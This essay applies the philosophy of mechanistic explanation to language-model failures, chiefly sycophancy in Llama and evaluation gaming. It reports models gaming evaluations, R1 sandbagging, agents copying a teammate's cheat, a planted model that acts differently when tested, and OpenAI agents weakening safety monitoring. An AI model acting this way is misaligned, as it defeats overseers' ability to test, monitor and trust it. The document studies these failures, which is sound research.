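Critics objected that this ideal implies that more detail always improves an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the objection to Levy and Bechtel in 2013 and lists Batterman and Rice among those who repeated it. The objection is serious because scientists routinely leave out details, and their explanations are often better for it. A printout of every multiplication Llama performs would contain far more detail than Chen and colleagues' account, but nobody would learn from it why the model defers to users.

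Craver denies that he is committed to wanting ever more detail. In correspondence reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he accepts that an "ideally complete" explanation would often be very unwieldy, and that scientists have legitimate practical reasons to leave things out. But he still seems to treat the unwieldy explanation as the ideal and every usable one as a compromise.

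Craver and Kaplan argued in 2020 that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that relevance depends on the phenomenon, which they specify as a contrast. An explanation can therefore be nearly complete for one contrast and explain very little about another. Suppose Llama answers D, the user asks "Are you sure?", and Llama switches to B. Heads that suppress the original answer may be most of the explanation for why it did not stay with D, but they do little to explain why it chose B rather than C, because suppressing D doesn't favour either one.

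Kohár and Krickel (2020), in *Compare and Contrast*, think this reply needs repair. One of their worries is that it produces too many mechanisms. If every contrast is a separate phenomenon, Llama's single answer seems to have one mechanism for "B rather than D" and another for "B rather than C". They also describe a "vertical" form of the original charge, in which the demand for more detail could return at every lower level. A rule that admits only relevant details excludes irrelevant heads, but each relevant head works by arithmetic that also seems relevant, and the arithmetic runs on transistors. They propose a modified account that they think avoids these problems.

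A reasonable rule is to examine a lower level only when something there could change the answer to the question. For example, the arithmetic inside an opinion head would matter if two versions of it predicted different answers to a user who named two options, but the make of the chip would almost never matter.

### Accurate explanations that explain badly

Franklin-Hall argues in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* that mechanists do not say how to choose the right parts and the right level. The main example is a nerve cell that releases signalling molecules at one end when it receives them at the other. Textbooks explain this by channels in the cell's membrane that open one after another along its length. Franklin-Hall constructs three other accounts that contain no false statements and also link the input to the output through organised parts, but are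 bad explanations. Each has a fairly close equivalent in a language model.

| Flaw | Nerve cell | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Cites a side effect instead of a cause | The membrane vibrates slightly, and calcium later enters the far end | A probe can read a pattern that later layers ignore, and the answer follows |
| Uses arbitrary parts | Four quarters of the cell, each changing the next | Layers 1–8, 9–16, 17–24 and 25–32, each changing the next |
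| Describes too fine a level | The movements of individual atoms | Every multiplication |

Mechanists have standards that are supposed to exclude such accounts. An explanation should cite causes, divide the system into its natural parts and describe it at the right level. Franklin-Hall argues that these standards are incomplete because nobody has explained how to apply them.

Interventions are fairly good at ruling out side effects. If researchers held the membrane still and the cell released its molecules anyway, they could leave the vibration out of the explanation. But interventions do not rule out arbitrarily chosen parts. Llama's answer does depend on layers 9–16, and patching the whole residual stream there can restore the correct answer. An explanation that divides the network into quarters is still hard to use, because removing eight layers would probably damage everything the model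 does, whereas removing a few opinion heads eliminates most of the sycophancy and barely reduces accuracy on plain questions.

One could prefer parts of the model that researchers can change separately, with a large effect on the failure and little effect on anything else. This criterion is usable, but the choice of parts then depends on what someone wants to change and what they want to leave alone.

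The best level also depends on how widely the explanation should apply. Yang and colleagues found that the layer where they could steer sycophancy over the widest usable range was layer 15 of 36 in SmolLM3, 13 of 32 in OLMo 3 and 12 of 32 in Tülu 3. An explanation based on layer 13 fits only OLMo 3, while "about two-fifths of the way through" fits all three models but is too vague for editing a particular one.

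### One true description or several

If the choice of parts depends on a purpose, a network may have no single correct description. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues instead that a trained network that generalises to new data contains a unique explanation of its own behaviour, called the "ur-explanation". On this view, the explanation consists of the computations the network performs on its learned representations, and the researcher's task is to extract it.

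One measure of success is explanatory faithfulness, which is how closely the activations an explanation predicts at each layer match the model's actual activations at that layer, over a given range of inputs. This is a stricter test than predicting the right output.

For example, Llama might first retrieve the correct answer, D, and then replace it with the user's choice, B. Or the user's opinion might redirect the retrieval, so that D never ranks first. Both accounts predict the output B, but they predict different intermediate activations. In the runs that Chen and colleagues examined, the correct answer never ranked first, which favours the second account.

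Ayonrinde and Jaburi support their view with a version of the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science. A theory that keeps making accurate new predictions is probably at least roughly true, since its success would otherwise be a miracle. Networks also predict new data well, so their internal structure probably corresponds to something real. Likewise, an explanation that correctly predicts a network's activations at every layer, including after interventions, has probably captured roughly what the network does.

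The argument gives some reason to think that there is structure to find. It is weaker support for there being only one correct explanation, because two different accounts might succeed equally well, and the small networks that Méloux and colleagues studied had thousands of explanations that fitted perfectly. Faithfulness also can't be the only standard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a complete trace of a network's calculations is always available. The trace is perfectly faithful because it matches every activation, but they agree that it is usually a poor explanation.

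Williams and colleagues reject the idea that a network has what they call a "One True Decomposition". They discuss sparse autoencoders, which find more or fewer features in the same network depending on the researcher's settings. With finer settings, one feature may split into several, which looks like a defect if the network is assumed to have one correct list of features. Williams and colleagues prefer explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often takes several models suited to different aims. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) similarly treats accounts in terms of neurons, features and circuits as compatible descriptions at different scales.

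The two sides are closer than they first appear. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the ideal explanation depends on its user's goals, since a guarantee of safety needs more precision than a rough method of steering. Pluralists can still reject some descriptions, because two accounts that predict different results for the same intervention cannot both be right. The two sides now disagree mostly about accounts that make all the same predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would expect one of them to be closer to what the network really does, while a pluralist could keep both.

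Evaluation gaming shows why the choice of description can matter. Gemini tended to behave better when it took a scenario for an ethics test and worse when it took one for a puzzle. An explanation with a single variable for "recognises a test" would therefore be a bad basis for predicting its behaviour, though it might be good enough to flag suspicious runs. Training the model to stop noticing tests could make it behave better in one scenario and worse in another.

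Even a faithful description of the network can also leave out causes of the failure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the study of the model itself, and note that people usually interact with a larger system that includes the software around it. When Vaid's agents copied a teammate's accepted cheat, for example, part of the cause was in a shared file. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition also excludes explanations by purpose, so a faithful account of a sycophantic network would not need to mention the reward that made it sycophantic.

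### How much of the effect does an account cover?

Under the usual definition of causal abstraction, a network either carries out an algorithm or does not. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to compare explanations that are only partly right. In practice, researchers also use graded measures.

Two common ones appear in *Sparse Transformer* (2026). P(whole) is the probability that the intact network gives to a particular next word. Then

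F = P(circuit alone) / P(whole)

C = P(circuit removed) / P(whole)

Researchers measure P(circuit alone) by setting every neuron outside the circuit to zero, and P(circuit removed) by setting the neurons inside it to zero. F is the share of the behaviour that the circuit produces by itself, and C is the share that remains when the circuit is removed, so a perfect circuit has an F of 1 and a C of 0. In one example, a circuit of 11 neurons had an F of 0.95 and a C of 0.2.

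These two shares add up to more than 1 because different parts of a network can do the same work. If a network had an exact backup for a circuit, both shares would be 1, because the circuit could produce the whole behaviour on its own and so could the rest of the network. A researcher who reported only F would miss the backup.

For sycophancy in Llama, the 13.5% that remained after Chen and colleagues patched the four strongest opinion heads is something like the second measure. Patching more heads made little further difference, so the remainder probably comes from elsewhere, such as components other than attention heads or information that reaches the answer through other token positions. The first measure would require copying only the opinion heads' output into a plain run, which nobody has done.

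Both measures also depend on the prompts. Suppose a model changes 5 of 100 correct answers when the user merely asks it to repeat them. It changes 45 when the user names a wrong option, and 45 when the user asks "Are you sure?". Researchers then restore a set of heads to their normal output and count again. The share of the effect that they recover is

(changes under pressure − changes after restoring the heads) / (changes under pressure − changes without pressure)

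| | User names a wrong option | User asks "Are you sure?" |
|---|---|---|
| Changes without pressure | 5 | 5 |
| Changes under pressure | 45 | 45 |
| Changes after restoring the heads | 9 | 41 |
| Share of the effect recovered | 36/40 = 90% | 4/40 = 10% |

A paper that tested only prompts naming an option would report that these heads account for 90% of sycophancy. Mixing the formats does not solve this, because the combined share depends on the mix. It is 82% if nine in ten test prompts name an option, and 18% if nine in ten express doubt without naming one. Reporting each format separately, and listing the formats nobody has tried, is more informative.

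These numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic. In Llama, the effects of early heads were only weakly correlated between these two situations. The other formats Chen and colleagues tried had correlations of 0.73 to 0.86 with the original, so the account covers them much better.

### Is full understanding the wrong goal?

Some critics think the search for mechanisms is itself a mistake. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that AI models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of weak interactions produce behaviour that nobody can infer from the parts. They argue that researchers should start from the higher-level properties of AI models, just as meteorologists forecast the weather without tracking every molecule.

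Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that an advanced model is too large for a short explanation to be complete. Its weights fill terabytes, whereas an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fill a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model could probably have been far smaller. A short explanation will therefore leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

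Some attempts to explain models mechanistically have had disappointing results. In 2021, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different collection of text. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla used for one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components accounted for less of the model's performance. Sparse autoencoders later did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

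Williams and colleagues reject the charge of reductionism in a footnote, because a mechanistic explanation need not favour the lowest level. The encyclopedia also describes the link between mechanism and reductionism as a common misunderstanding. Meteorologists, for example, explain storms with mechanisms whose parts include weather fronts.

A language model's size is a strong reason to doubt that a paragraph could explain the whole model. It is a much weaker reason to doubt a short explanation of one failure, because most of the model is irrelevant to why it gave one particular response rather than another. Chen and colleagues' account of why Llama adopts a wrong answer that the user names fits in a paragraph. But a short explanation can still miss unusual cases. Theirs does not cover a user who expresses doubt without naming an answer, and the Chinchilla circuit did not fully cover a new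 format. If an explanation doesn't state which cases it covers, people may rely on it where it fails.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. They report using it to make models more honest and more resistant to attack. But changing these patterns also intervenes on a model's internal parts, so most philosophers would count a good explanation of this kind as mechanistic. The method has similar difficulties too. Feng and colleagues found that much of an apparent effect of test awareness came from steering the model directly towards refusal.

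A reader's comment on Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay suggests that the two approaches can be combined. In a small Llama model fine-tuned on Marcus Aurelius, 13 of 15 new features had almost no effect when removed one at a time. Some groups of features that were active together had two to seven times the effect of the strongest single feature. This is one informal report about one small model, but it is consistent with the idea that the useful parts of a network are larger than single features and smaller than the whole network.

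Hendrycks and Hiscott object that nobody has shown that AI reasoning consists of steps a person could grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, on the other side of the debate, also treat this claim as a conjecture, which they call explanatory optimism, and say that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed if it is false. The successes so far do not settle the question because, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), most detailed analyses of circuits concern small models, narrow tasks or artificial benchmarks.

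### When to stop

Investigators could always study a deeper level or test another prompt format, so they need a rule for when to stop. A practical one is to stop when every explanation that still fits the evidence implies that the same fix will keep working. Many details of the model may still be unknown, but learning them would not change what the developer should do.

For some failures this point comes early, as when an ambiguous document led R1 to sandbag. The remaining explanations might differ on how the ambiguity affected the network, but they would all predict that clearer wording helps.

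"Hold" has to include what happens later and elsewhere. Removing Llama's opinion heads would immediately stop most deference to named answers, but further training with a reward that still favoured agreement might strengthen another route to the same behaviour. Knowing about the heads could therefore be enough for developers who plan no further training. Otherwise, they need to know about the reward as well. The rule therefore often requires both constitutive and etiological explanations, even when the only aim is a repair.

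In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for two incidents in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence. If so, clearer limits on what agents may change might be enough, but if the agents were trying to avoid oversight, they might look for a way around those limits. Because the remedy depends on which explanation is correct, the investigation is unfinished by this rule.

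The rule's weakness is that it depends on investigators having thought of the right explanations. If they missed one, agreement among the rest proves little, so they have reason to investigate for longer when a failed remedy would do serious harm.

### Sycophancy and evaluation gaming, item by item

In studying sycophancy in Llama, Chen and colleagues checked whether the opinion heads were just induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Seven of the model's 1,024 heads met both standard criteria for induction heads, and none of the ten strongest opinion heads was among them.

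The comparison with the base model also helps connect the heads to training. Training as an assistant more than doubled the effect of the strongest early heads, but the average effect of the ten strongest answer retrieval heads barely changed, from 0.117 to 0.118 on a scale where 1 means fully restoring the original answer. The training therefore did not strengthen all the relevant heads equally. It is still unknown which aspect of the training strengthened the early ones.

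The account covers a narrow range of cases. The questions came from 15 scientific, medical and technical subjects, leaving out most problems that need calculation, and each had one correct answer. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* also studied the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, and included cases where the model gives up a neutral position to endorse the user's opinion. These cases have no correct answer to restore, so researchers would need another measure to test whether the opinion heads are responsible.

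Evaluation gaming itself is hard to find in some of the models researchers have examined. Heidari and colleagues reserved the top score on their scale for outputs that showed the model strategically adapting to a test. At most 0.2% of outputs from any of the six finished models received that score, and at most 0.4% from any earlier Olmo 3 checkpoint. A model could adapt without showing it in its words, but then researchers could not identify what needs explaining from the outputs alone.

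It is also unclear whether the signals that probes detect are representations of being tested. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria for representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and changing the activations must be able to make the model misrepresent the property. Probes provide evidence that activations carry this information in many models. Steering can make some models generate statements that they are being tested when they otherwise would not, which is some evidence that misrepresentation can be induced. There is much less evidence that models use the information to determine their behavior.

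The opinion heads do well on information and use, but only the same untried experiment, copying their output into a plain run, could provide evidence of misrepresentation.

Donnelly and colleagues describe earlier work that does link recognition to behaviour, in a model deliberately trained to write type hints (optional labels in computer code) during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering the model towards "deployment" made it write fewer type hints. This shows that the method can work when such a link exists, but not that other models have one. They also cite evidence that learning about evaluations in training may make models behave more safely, even when the models never mention a test. In another study they cite, adding or removing remarks about being evaluated changed how often models took covert actions, so such remarks may matter more for some behaviours than for others.

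| Item | Sycophancy | Evaluation gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomenon | Clear for factual questions: a correct answer changes when the user names a wrong one | Often unclear, because few studies compare matched tests and real use |
| Triggers | Well tested for stated opinions; bare doubt has large effects only in some models | Partly tested: format, content and stated purpose all matter and are hard to separate |
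| Internal parts | Strong evidence for opinion heads in Llama, tentative evidence for heads that suppress an answer | Recognition is readable in many models, but its normal effect on choices is uncertain |
| Training history | Retraining shows that the choice of source models matters in OLMo 3; assistant training strengthened the heads in Llama | Remarks about tests increase at some stages in Olmo 3, for unknown reasons |
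| Incentive | Reversing which replies training favours reverses the effect in OLMo 3; reward models favour agreement on a minority of prompts | Plausible when different graded tasks reward different behaviour, but untested |
| Joins between them | Tested from opinion to heads to answer; untested from data or reward to the heads | Tested from recognition to behaviour in a planted case, with some evidence in Claude; untested from there to a gap in real use |
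| Range | Three small models and several wordings; bare doubt, flattery and long conversations need separate accounts | Effects vary with the model, the test and what the model takes the test to be for |

A developer could use the sycophancy column to choose a remedy for one narrow failure. As long as nobody trains Llama further, suppressing the opinion heads should stop it from adopting most wrong answers that users name, but should help much less when users ask "Are you sure?". The evaluation gaming column does not yet show which remedy to choose. If the gap arises because models recognise tests, tests they cannot recognise would measure their behaviour in use more accurately. If the gap arises from uneven safety training, such tests could still miss the situations in which the model behaves badly, and the developer would also have to broaden the training.
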